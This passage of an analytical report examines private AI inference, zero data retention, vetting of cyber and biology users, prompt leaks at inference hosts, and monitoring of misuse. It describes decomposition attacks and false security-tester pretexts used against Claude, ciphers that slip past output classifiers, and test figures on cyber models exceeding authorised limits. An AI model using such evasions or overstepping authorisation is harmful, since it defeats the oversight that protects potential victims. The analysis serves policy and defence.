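| How a customer contests a flag | Through its report to Anthropic, which describes no separate appeal in its announcement | By choosing to share material with OpenAI |

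Under both systems the text is still readable while the model runs, a gap that OpenAI means to close with Private Inference.

### Why the customer may be the better reviewer

The customers who objected to the 30-day rule were concerned about who would review their material, because the law limits who may see much of it. Their own staff already have the training and clearance to read it. If the provider's staff review it, a customer must either break its own rules or keep its most sensitive work away from the model.

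The customer's staff also know more than the provider's reviewers. Suppose the software flags a series of requests for help in mapping the bank's internal network. A reviewer at Anthropic would see what looks like the early stage of an attack and would have no good way to check. The bank's security desk can find out in a few minutes whether its own testers were running an exercise that week. Anthropic says that human review is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, and both are easier for someone who can ask the employee.

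The customer also usually has a strong reason to take the alert seriously. If a thief is using the bank's stolen access key, or the bank's own agent starts damaging its files, the bank is the likely victim. Anthropic notes that large firms have long monitored their employees for insider threats and want help extending this to AI agents. EFS gives these firms another source of alerts for the monitoring they already do.

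Supporters can add that, without EFS, many of these firms would realistically be monitored less. Before EFS, a bank that could not accept retention used older Claude models under ZDR, where the checks look at one request at a time. Moving the bank's work to Fable with EFS adds some monitoring across requests. On this comparison the arrangement improves safety, though the bank also gains a more capable model.

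Several companies that helped design EFS say it will change what they do. In a statement Anthropic published, one said the safeguards would let it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it previously could not. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that ZDR-style safety systems may lower the barrier to AI in finance and healthcare, depending on how companies implement them and what regulators say. The evidence for the benefit is still limited. Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic's design partners were large buyers who had volunteered. Neither company has published figures on how many firms adopted a model because of these systems.

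### When the customer is the suspect

The argument is strongest when the wrongdoer is an outsider. It is much weaker when the wrongdoer belongs to the organisation, and it weakens further the more senior that person is. A bank's security team will probably catch a junior employee who tries to build malware on the bank's account, but if the head of that team is responsible, they will receive the alert about their own misuse.

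If the whole organisation is dishonest, sending it the alert does harm, because it tells the attacker that the software has detected something. The attacker can also learn something about what the software detects from a Safety Case listing the flagged conversations, and try again differently. Anthropic's reviewers could have looked at the same conversations without telling anyone. Defenders of private service would reply that a criminal group is unlikely to be approved, but that depends on an approval test that neither company has described publicly.

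An honest customer also has mixed motives. A firm that confirms its employee misused the model may have to tell a regulator, and may lose access to a tool that thousands of its staff depend on. Marking the case as a false alarm is much easier. Anthropic asks the customer to report back, but the announcement sets no deadline and no penalty for failing to do so. Anthropic's Usage Policy still applies, so a firm that ignored repeated alerts would be taking a risk.

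The customer also needs staff to investigate alerts. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. He added that PSP detects misuse while protecting privacy, but that it is not a record for forensic investigations, and OpenAI has not claimed that it is. A large bank has people on duty around the clock to handle alerts. A mid-sized insurer may have two people who already get more alerts than they can read, and alerts about Claude would add to their backlog.

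A customer that holds the storage keys and sets the access policies can presumably also stop the scans, deliberately or by mistake, by revoking a key or deleting a folder. Anthropic's software writes the records, so it could detect missing ones, and Anthropic could then cut off access. The company's announcement doesn't describe such a check. Without one, an administrator who misused the model could delete the evidence.

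### Acting on an alert without the text

Under both systems, the provider must sometimes decide what to do about an account when it can't read the conversations that caused the alert. OpenAI might receive a high-severity signal in the category "cyber". It can suspend the account, which may stop an attack or cut off a hospital's security team during an authorised test. It can instead wait for the customer's explanation, which it can't check.

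OpenAI says the signal is similar to what its existing safety systems send it about ZDR customers, so the company already makes some decisions this way. PSP extends the practice to patterns across many interactions, which are harder to judge because each request may be harmless and any suspicion depends on how a program has connected them.

Appeals are hardest for the customers the system is supposed to serve. To persuade OpenAI that its lawyers were doing legitimate work, a law firm may have to hand over the conversations, which may contain a client's privileged documents. The privilege usually belongs to the client, so the firm cannot give it up for its own convenience. The firm could offer a summary, but OpenAI would have to trust it. OpenAI's Tetali counts appeals among the difficulties of such designs.

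It might help if the provider and the customer agreed in advance on an outside lawyer or security firm, with the necessary clearance, to read disputed conversations and report only a conclusion. Neither company's announcement mentions such a reviewer. Scott DePasquale, who runs the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group of large US financial firms, says eight of its members worked with Anthropic on the conditions under which a person may look at the records. Anthropic's announcement does not state those conditions, so a reader cannot tell whether they provide for disputes.

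The provider also learns less from its mistakes. Anthropic had wanted the records partly to reduce false positives, but under EFS it can't use the customer's text to train models or classifiers. It learns of a false alarm only if the customer reports it, and it may never learn of an attack that a scan missed.

Keeping each customer's records separately could also hide attacks that involve several customers. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If an attacker split such an operation equally among the accounts of five companies, each company would store a fifth of the evidence. Anthropic says its monitoring connects activity across accounts, but it does not say whether this includes accounts of different customers. Anthropic could still compare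 alerts from the five companies if each company's share of the activity was suspicious enough to trigger one.

### Who cannot get it

A solicitor with two employees owes her clients the same confidentiality as a firm with two thousand. To use Fable under EFS, she needs Anthropic's approval, a cloud account with storage and encryption keys, and someone to review Safety Cases. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", but the reviewer costs more than the storage. In a firm that small, the solicitor would probably be the reviewer, and the conversations the software flagged may be her own.

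She might get private service through a product built on Claude, such as a tool for drafting contracts. Anthropic allows some suppliers to extend the temporary ZDR option to their own eligible customers on agreed terms, and it is working on support for outside products under EFS. She would then not need the cloud account, but depending on the product's design, the supplier may hold the conversations and employ the people who read flagged ones. Those people have no more right to see her clients' documents than Anthropic's reviewers did. The supplier is also responsible for users about whom it may know only a name and a payment card.

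Individuals cannot get private service, because neither system extends to consumer plans. It makes sense for OpenAI to tie ZDR to approval, because an approved business has a contract, a reputation and staff who can deal with an alert. A person using a free account has none of these, and sending them the full alert would leave the suspected user to investigate their own conduct.

Privacy therefore depends on the institution sending the text rather than on how sensitive the text is. OpenAI's staff may be unable to read a patient's description of her symptoms if a hospital with ZDR sends it to the model, but neither ZDR nor PSP applies if she types the same description into ChatGPT at home.

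## The case for vetting users of dangerous capabilities

When OpenAI approves a hospital for zero data retention (ZDR), the approval covers whatever the hospital's staff ask, from discharge letters to virology. People who favour vetting by capability would instead let anyone use an ordinary model privately without applying. The provider would ask for credentials only for the few abilities that can do great harm, such as advanced virology or writing exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system). It would decide separately whether a customer may use such an ability and whether the customer may keep its text private.

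Vetting users of dangerous capabilities is appealing largely because most sensitive text is not dangerous. A patient describing her symptoms needs privacy but not help with advanced virology. If the model won't help an unvetted stranger build a weapon, the provider has much less reason to read what the stranger types.

No developer runs this arrangement in full. OpenAI and Anthropic both vet customers for dangerous capabilities, but neither offers private service to everyone else. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) develops the vetting half and lists privacy concerns among the drawbacks of vetting.

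### Checking the answer and then the person

The dual-use dilemma is that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system and has split that request into innocent-looking questions (a decomposition attack). A provider that judges only the content will turn away some researchers and help some attackers, wherever it draws the line.

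Existing safeguards do not solve this. Removing the knowledge from the model takes it away from researchers too. Training the model to consider the user's purpose is not much better, because the model can infer the purpose only from what the user types, and anyone can type that they work on vaccines. Wybitul therefore wants evidence from outside the conversation that is hard to fake, and proposes this procedure:

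1. The provider defines risk categories in advance, such as advanced virology, and publishes the verification that each one requires.
2. A classifier checks whether the model's answer belongs to one of the categories.
3. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the required verification, and stops the answer if not.

There would be only two levels at first. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need an organisational email address and confirmation from an authorised representative of the institution. Outside companies that already check identities would do the verifying. The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

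Sorting answers by topic has an advantage for private inference that Wybitul does not discuss. Anthropic wanted records because checking one request at a time misses an attack spread over many. But a check that tests only whether an answer contains advanced virology will catch every sufficiently advanced piece of a split-up virology question, without records of the earlier pieces. Such a check could run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) without showing the provider anything.

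This works only if the pieces fall within the category. A script that copies files to another server is general programming, even if it is the last step of a data theft. The framework therefore suits biology better than cyberattacks, and most of Anthropic's examples involve cyberattacks.

The proposal also keeps more records than vetting users requires. Wybitul suggests that when the classifier is confident, the system should refuse an unverified user and explain which verification is missing. In borderline cases, it should continue the answer but log more and review the exchange later. Verified users should get their answers without interruption, "with background logging for audit purposes". Both verified users and unverified users who ask borderline questions would therefore lose some privacy.

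### Gradient routing

The classifier in this scheme must be able to understand the output of the model it monitors. If the classifier is small and fast, a user may be able to get the model to answer in a disguised form, such as a cipher, that the classifier can't decode. A larger classifier catches more but slows every answer.

Wybitul proposes to avoid this by building the detector into the model with gradient routing, a training method that makes only a chosen part of the network learn from chosen examples. The developer would add a small expert module to the model and train that module only on examples from one risk category, such as advanced virology. A gate in front of the module would learn to open for those examples. If this worked, the virology knowledge would end up in the module, and the model would have to open the gate to use it. Opening the gate would trigger the check on the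 user's credentials.

The paper reports no experiments and calls the approach theoretical. Gradient routing itself comes from a 2024 paper that Wybitul co-wrote, and it has shown promise in creating specialised modules in smaller models. It is unknown whether it works in large language models and with this kind of gate. The developer would also have to choose the risk categories before the main training run, so a danger discovered after release would have no gate.

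Another difficulty is that some virology texts in the training data could go unlabelled. The rest of the network could then learn from them, and the model might answer without opening the gate. Wybitul acknowledges that missed detections are a challenge and suggests adjusting the detection threshold, but that would not help if the rest of the network had already learned the material.

The procedure does not depend on gradient routing, since a provider could use ordinary classifiers on the model's output, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. The paper's title still overstates its contents, which are a reasonable design for access control and an untested idea for improving one component.

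### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity

OpenAI has run such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026 to reduce refusals for people who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Defenders often need the same things as attackers, such as a working exploit, which defenders can use to confirm that a repair has closed the hole.

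OpenAI's reasoning is close to Wybitul's. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model. The company wants clear, objective criteria and does not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In practice, it still has considerable discretion because it reviews each application. One factor it considers is the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which favours large and well-known organisations.

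OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference between access levels with two requests. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to find affected versions, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the demonstration. When the user asked to have it run against a live target, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group of users, complied.

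Since August the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after OpenAI's suite of security products. OpenAI described them as follows at the end of November:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (general-purpose) | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (newer, general-purpose) | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
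| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Open to all Red organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with a further approval |

OpenAI vets users and also limits what each approval unlocks, depending on the model. For example, a Blue approval that loosens restrictions on GPT-6 Sol does not loosen them on GPT-6.2 Astra.

The big step in dangerous ability is from Blue to Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests in testing, including bypassing authentication and developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model but leaves in place the model's own training to refuse. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security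 Flaws* (2026) reports a similar result from a November test, in which GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra with Blue refused them all. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI.

The requirements rise with the tier. An individual can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. It also turns off password sign-in and email and text-message codes. The key and the sign-in restrictions make it harder for a thief to take over a vetted person's account, which the initial identity check cannot do.

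To apply, organisations describe their security work and the systems they expect to use. An administrator then turns on Blue or Red for chosen staff or projects. Red requires separate approval and stronger verification. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from approved network addresses. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, still warns that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

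Some security researchers think the limits are too tight. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report of complaints that Blue leaves defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's own figures somewhat support the complaint, at least for advanced work, since 2.0% is hardly different from 1.5%.

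### Biology

OpenAI's equivalent for the life sciences is open only to organisations. The terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* cover OpenAI's general-purpose models. Applicants must prove their identity and have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

OpenAI also asks an applicant to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and must generally cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that breaks the terms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes checks like these for organisations seeking private service. A customer that passed them would be a better candidate for holding its own records than one that only had a compliance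 department.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life-science research, has a separate application process. OpenAI's *Request access* describes it as a research preview for eligible institutions. OpenAI also sponsors access for trusted developers who build defences against biological threats. The biology programme's terms contain nothing about data retention, so an approved laboratory's existing settings presumably still apply.

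### Mythos for partners and Fable for everyone else

Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for approved partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that it did so because of the models' advanced cyber and biological capabilities, and that the partners for Mythos 5.1 work in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. In its list of Covered Models, Anthropic gives no criteria for becoming a partner and tells interested customers to contact their account team, so an outsider can learn much less from the list than from OpenAI's published tiers.

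Unlike the refusal that Wybitul proposed, Fable 5's fallback to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 still gives the user a reply. If the classifier mistakenly flags a medical student's question about a pathogen, the student gets a slightly worse answer instead of none. An attacker may also get an answer, but from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous.

The fallback still annoyed customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic said on 1 September that medical and biology questions would now trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users might see about 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity. Those cuts suggest that many of the earlier interventions affected harmless requests, as Anthropic had warned they would. The figures don't show whether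 the looser classifiers also let dangerous requests through more often.

This kind of fallback could in principle support private service for unvetted users. Eligible customers can already use the weaker model under ZDR, so sending a request there creates no new danger. But the fallback doesn't address requests that the classifier misses, and Anthropic wants its records for those.

### What vetted users give up

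Vetting for private service gives the provider a reason to see less of a customer's text, while vetting for dangerous capabilities often gives it a reason to see more. Suppose Anthropic has accepted our bank for the temporary ZDR option on Fable 5.2 and has approved its penetration testers, who attack the bank's own systems to find weaknesses, as partners for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic keeps no copy of the lawyer's merger agreement, but it keeps everything the testers type for at least 30 days because the temporary option covers only Fable. The testers have gained a capability but have less privacy than the lawyer, although they work for the same customer and have passed an additional check. They would get some of the privacy back if Anthropic let the bank use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for Mythos and hold the testers' records itself.

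In April OpenAI warned that its permissive cyber models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention (ZDR), especially for customers who reached them through another company's platform. It now treats access to the models and ZDR as separate permissions. Approval for Blue or Red does not include ZDR, and an organisation that already has ZDR does not automatically lose it under OpenAI's rules.

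Organisations with ZDR do face an extra restriction. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can temporarily suspend any customer's access to its cyber models, apparently for seven days, if suspicious activity passes a threshold. For ZDR customers it also blocks individual requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer, probably because without logs it cannot review a doubtful request later and has to act at once. A security team with ZDR may therefore meet more refusals than a similar team whose text OpenAI keeps, even though both have passed the same vetting.

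Individuals are the worst off. A freelance researcher who has proved her identity and bought a security key can get Daybreak Blue through a paid ChatGPT plan, but ZDR does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT. She therefore has less privacy than the bank's lawyer, even though OpenAI trusts her with more capability.

The trade has a reasonable basis. For most customers, classifiers and trained refusals stop many harmful requests before the model answers them. Vetted customers face fewer of these safeguards, so the records are one of the few remaining ways to notice that something has gone wrong. Even if the customer is honest, harm may come from a thief or from the model itself. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that the model acts against its user's intentions. Vetting the customer does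 not change how often the model does this. In OpenAI's tests without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber went beyond its authorised limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

But vetted security teams also have some of the strongest reasons for privacy. A penetration tester's conversations with the model may describe unrepaired holes in a bank's systems. ETV Bharat reports that the security company Dragos tested GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant, where the model found two unknown flaws in software that manages data from protective relays. The flaws could expose the logic that trips circuit breakers. A provider that stored such conversations from hundreds of teams would hold a catalogue of unrepaired weaknesses, making it an obvious target for the attackers the programme aims to defeat.

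### Could one customer have both?

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical, the highest level of danger in its safety policy. If an approved customer's requests fail and the project uses zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI advises the customer to check that Private Safety Processing is set up. This implies that OpenAI already lets vetted customers use the model without its staff reading their text, provided that the customers hold the records and automated systems scan those records. Ordinary ZDR, which has only the checks on single interactions, is apparently not enough at this level.

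This is a sensible condition, and it protects fairly well against stolen credentials. A thief would need a key to an approved project and would have to send requests from an approved network address. The scans might also detect a change in behaviour.

The scans have more trouble with honest customers such as penetration testers, whose normal work looks like an attack. OpenAI learns almost nothing from a "cyber, high" alert about a customer whose approved job is breaking into systems. It would need to know whether the customer had permission to attack that particular target. IBTimes Australia reports that the company has added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, but doesn't explain how they work.

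One way would be for the customer to register its systems in advance. Software could then compare each target with the list, and an alert that the model had attacked an unlisted machine would be useful even to someone who couldn't read the conversation. OpenAI already advises customers to check each sensitive action by an AI agent against the approved scope before the agent takes it.

The arrangement gets weaker when other companies stand between the provider and the user. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that lets approved firms build the cyber models into security products and services for their own clients. The partner may then be the only one that knows which systems the client owns. If the client's records are also private, OpenAI has to rely on the partner for both vetting and investigation, which is probably why it singled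 out third-party platforms in April.

Provider-blind inference would be a further step. The TEE could check credentials and hold the list of targets, releasing only the fact that a request had gone outside its permitted scope. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published access terms for their vetted programmes do not mention this option. The program in the TEE would have to recognise attacks without help from the provider's staff. Nobody has shown that this works, and a model that will carry out nearly every advanced attack request would be a poor choice for testing it.

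## The case for private inference without vetting

The most permissive position removes the provider's approval altogether and makes private inference the default for everyone, on any model.

Supporters of private inference without vetting begin with individuals, whom OpenAI's and Anthropic's private arrangements leave out. If a woman asks ChatGPT how to leave a violent husband, a leak of her question could harm her more than a leaked merger agreement could harm a bank. She may also never learn that a court has demanded her chats.

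### What can happen to a stored prompt

Supporters cite the 20 million chats that OpenAI had to hand over in its dispute with the New York Times as a warning about keeping readable text. OpenAI accepted part of this argument when, while fighting that demand, it put client-side encryption for ChatGPT on its long-term roadmap so that even OpenAI could not access private conversations.

Supporters also worry about the provider. If a safety program is allowed to pass on messages that meet certain criteria, the provider can widen those criteria later, perhaps because a government asks it to. Some want providers to publish how often staff use such exceptions, in a form that outsiders can verify.

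Stored text can also be stolen. In November 2026 the security company Dragos published the best evidence so far of how often prompts leak.

### The planted-secrets test

In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, reported that the company had sent AI services about two million prompts containing planted secrets. From July to November, each prompt contained a web link or login credentials that existed nowhere else, so any use of one proved that somebody had read that prompt. Some of the credentials were working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, where Dragos could watch what a thief did next.

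*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dragos found attackers stealing data from three companies that host AI models. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew about it until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys. They tried some of the keys within hours and used them in tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services. Real customers' requests ran through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those as well.

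Other leaks required no break-in. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, resellers on one marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Some US-based providers forwarded prompts to AI organisations in China, and one planted link ended up in a company's internal chat there. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Dragos sent it. Several leaks involved requests marked for zero data retention (ZDR).

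OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to model providers, responded by removing three providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, in some cases as a precaution. OpenRouter now plans to run similar tests continuously and to require proof before it restores ZDR status.

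It is not certain which providers OpenRouter removed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, a Colombian report, names Together AI, Phala and Novita. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Only Phala is on both lists. ENTER.CO may have taken its list from OpenRouter, which links to incident notices from those three providers without saying that it removed them.

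The notices are more useful than the lists because they describe different ways of losing data. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Critics of retention warn of this danger, since an outsider cannot download samples the company has not kept. At Phala, an attacker got into a server while it was processing requests. Novita mistakenly sent some requests to another company, the model developer MiniMax, for more than five months.

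Deleting prompts after processing would have prevented the theft at Together AI, but not the other two incidents. It probably would not have prevented the large October theft either, because the stolen data covered only a few short periods, which looks more like copying live traffic than copying an archive. Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The test therefore supports hiding text during processing at least as strongly as it supports deleting it afterwards.

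The study is weaker evidence against Anthropic's 30-day rule or OpenAI's logs. Dragos found three breached hosts, and Techno-Science notes that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Moore suggests going directly to a first-tier provider as one way to reduce the risk. But the method detects only thieves who use what they steal. Someone who read a merger agreement and traded on it would have left no trace, so the true losses may be larger.

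The test supports the case against vetting in one respect, because the weak points were the hosts and resellers, and checking customers more carefully would not have stopped any of the leaks.

### Why supporters object to identity checks

Provider-blind inference hides what a person writes, but an identity check still leaves a record that the person uses the service. That record alone could endanger some people, such as a worker who wants help describing his employer's fraud to a regulator, or a gay teenager in a country that punishes homosexuality. Others lack the documents to pass a check. OpenAI has required an identity check through Persona for some access to GPT-5, and Anthropic has required a phone number to open an account.

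Records about customers can leak even when their prompts do not. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that hackers used a deceptive text message to get into Mixpanel, an analytics company working for OpenAI, and exposed account information about some developers who used OpenAI's API. These developers had not chosen Mixpanel and probably did not know it held data about them.

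No one knows how many people an identity check turns away. Providing a phone number or payment card is a much smaller burden than passing the checks for Daybreak Blue, and many users would accept it. The objection is strongest against a rule that makes everyone prove their identity to protect against a few people, when most users want help with something harmless.

A service can be built so that it does not learn who is asking, though this takes extra work. Apple sends requests to its private cloud through relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly. The relays hide the user's network address from Apple as long as the relay companies don't collude with it. Apple also uses a fraud check that carries eight bits of information about the user, which can sort people into at most 256 groups. Apple does not disclose what the bits mean. Meta uses a similar relay for its private processing of WhatsApp messages.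 The security firm Trail of Bits found that a malicious server could have defeated this protection by giving a particular user a special encryption key.

### Services that already admit the public

Apple's and Meta's services are the largest examples of private inference without customer vetting, but they handle a limited set of tasks, such as summarising messages, so people cannot use them for arbitrary research projects.

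A small company called sol pbc offers individuals something closer to general private processing. Its journal program, solstone, uses an AI model to organise what the user writes. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) explain that the company would rather everyone ran the model on their own computer. For people whose machines are too old, it runs the same small model on protected hardware in Microsoft's cloud for a fee. *confidential processing* mentions no check on who the customers are or what they do.

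Before the journal sends anything, it checks, on the user's own device, signed evidence from the processor and the graphics chip. If any check fails, it sends nothing. The expected values are built into the open-source program the user installed, so sol pbc cannot change what the journal accepts without visibly issuing a new release to everyone. A court order to start copying one customer's prompts would therefore be hard to carry out in secret, provided that someone reads the releases.

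jer and extro are frank about what is missing. The company can see each customer's credential and network address. No outsider has audited the design or independently rebuilt the software to confirm that it matches. A cache of recent prompts stays in the protected machine's memory until newer material pushes it out or the machine restarts. Even so, they contrast their service with ZDR, which gives the customer's software nothing to check.

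Phala, NEAR AI and Venice also sell inference on protected hardware. Phala, for instance, served DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, through OpenRouter. Anyone with suitable hardware can already run such a model privately. Private cloud service gives the same privacy to people who cannot afford the hardware, which is a good reason to offer it without vetting.

This reason does not apply to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, since only their developers and chosen cloud partners can run them. People who would vet only for dangerous capabilities could accept every service described here. The disagreement is over private access to the strongest closed models, which the public services have not offered.

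OpenAI may eventually extend private inference beyond its business test. IT之家 reported that Shekar, the employee whom interested companies are to contact, called the test the first step towards private intelligence for everyone and said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity to expand. But the invitation was addressed to businesses and institutions, and no terms for individuals had appeared by late November, so it is unclear whether "everyone" includes people without a paid plan or a verified identity.

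### When the protection is missing or incomplete

Phala is an awkward example for supporters because it runs only TEE-based inference. Miller explains that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so it wasn't using the TEE's protection. The attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. He argues that the hardware should have stopped the theft if used properly. An open-source developer had already reported that some of Phala's production traffic passed through software in bypass mode.

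Phala's *Security incident notice* (June 2026) describes an earlier flaw that let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to some customers' protected machines. The script may have read decrypted settings.

Miller found security problems at two other services, NEAR AI and Venice. NEAR AI had left a control route in its model-serving software without a password, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker used a second bug to reach it and run malicious code inside the protected environment. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August. At Venice, the key that encrypts the model's answers was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed this. Miller says the only professional audit of the software was one in 2025, of a component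 that these services share.

Miller notes that TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three removals, though that is a small sample. The failures suggest that the technology works only when someone checks it, and most individuals can't. A bank can hire an auditor, but a private user needs software like the solstone journal, which does the checking and stops when something is wrong. Customers who reached Phala through OpenRouter probably had no such check on their side.

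### The attack that nobody can investigate

Opponents argue that private inference without vetting would leave investigators with little evidence after a serious attack. Suppose criminals shut down a hospital's computers with software that an AI model helped them write, and the police trace some of the work to a private service. If the provider kept ordinary logs, it could search for the conversations and perhaps find the next target. If approved customers kept the records, the police could at least go to the company involved. With private inference and no vetting, the provider might have only the times and sizes of some requests and a payment it can't trace to anyone, and only the attacker would have the text.

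One reply is that the safety check can run inside the TEE and stop a request before it does harm. Meta does this with a separate model that checks message summaries against its standards. OpenAI's roadmap goes further and would let a small group of vetted staff see serious cases, such as threats to life or plans for cyberattacks. That would help investigators, but the provider could then read those conversations, and supporters of unvetted access doubt that the exception would stay narrow.

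Another reply is that investigators can trace attackers without reading their prompts. Dragos tracked its thieves through their calls to Amazon's services and identified a penetration-testing tool they had added, without seeing their conversations with an AI model. Attacks on computers usually leave this kind of evidence with the victim. A biological attack might leave far less, and evidence from the victim arrives only after the harm has begun.

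Supporters can also argue that a careful attacker will avoid a logged service and run an open-weight model privately, so the records mostly expose innocent people. This argument is weaker the further open-weight models trail closed ones. If a closed model has no open equivalent, the attacker has no private alternative, and a provider that offered private inference without vetting would be supplying an ability it could otherwise withhold.

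Supporters often compare private inference with end-to-end encrypted messaging, which many countries allow even though criminals use it and nobody can search the messages later. The comparison holds when someone discusses symptoms or debts with a model. It is much less convincing for a model that can write a working exploit, because the model would do part of the criminals' work, whereas a messaging service only carries their plans.

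## How much misuse shows only across many requests

Every proposal to restrict private inference assumes that a provider without readable records will miss serious misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both say it will, but Anthropic is defending its retention rule and OpenAI is arguing for a monitoring system it wants customers to accept. The attacks Anthropic has caught can help test this assumption, because the company has published what the attackers did and, in some cases, what first drew its attention.

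Misuse shows only across many requests when no single request would have revealed it. Almost every serious attack takes more than one request, but if any one of them would have revealed the attack, a classifier that checks one request at a time could have caught it. Such a classifier also works under zero data retention (ZDR) or inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### The espionage campaign of 2025

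Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation that the company noticed in mid-September 2025. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and says a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

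The attackers combined Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with their own control software. This software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no copy had the context that would have revealed its malicious purpose. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

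Cross-request monitoring is meant to catch attacks like this one. But Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It doesn't specify whether its systems recognised what the requests had in common or simply how many there were.

The number of requests may have been enough to start the investigation, without stored text or a person reading it. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type. Anthropic inferred from this tempo and volume that Claude was working largely unattended. It also compared the amount of data going in with the amount of text coming out, and concluded that Claude was analysing stolen information. A provider can see the timing and size of requests and responses even under provider-blind inference.

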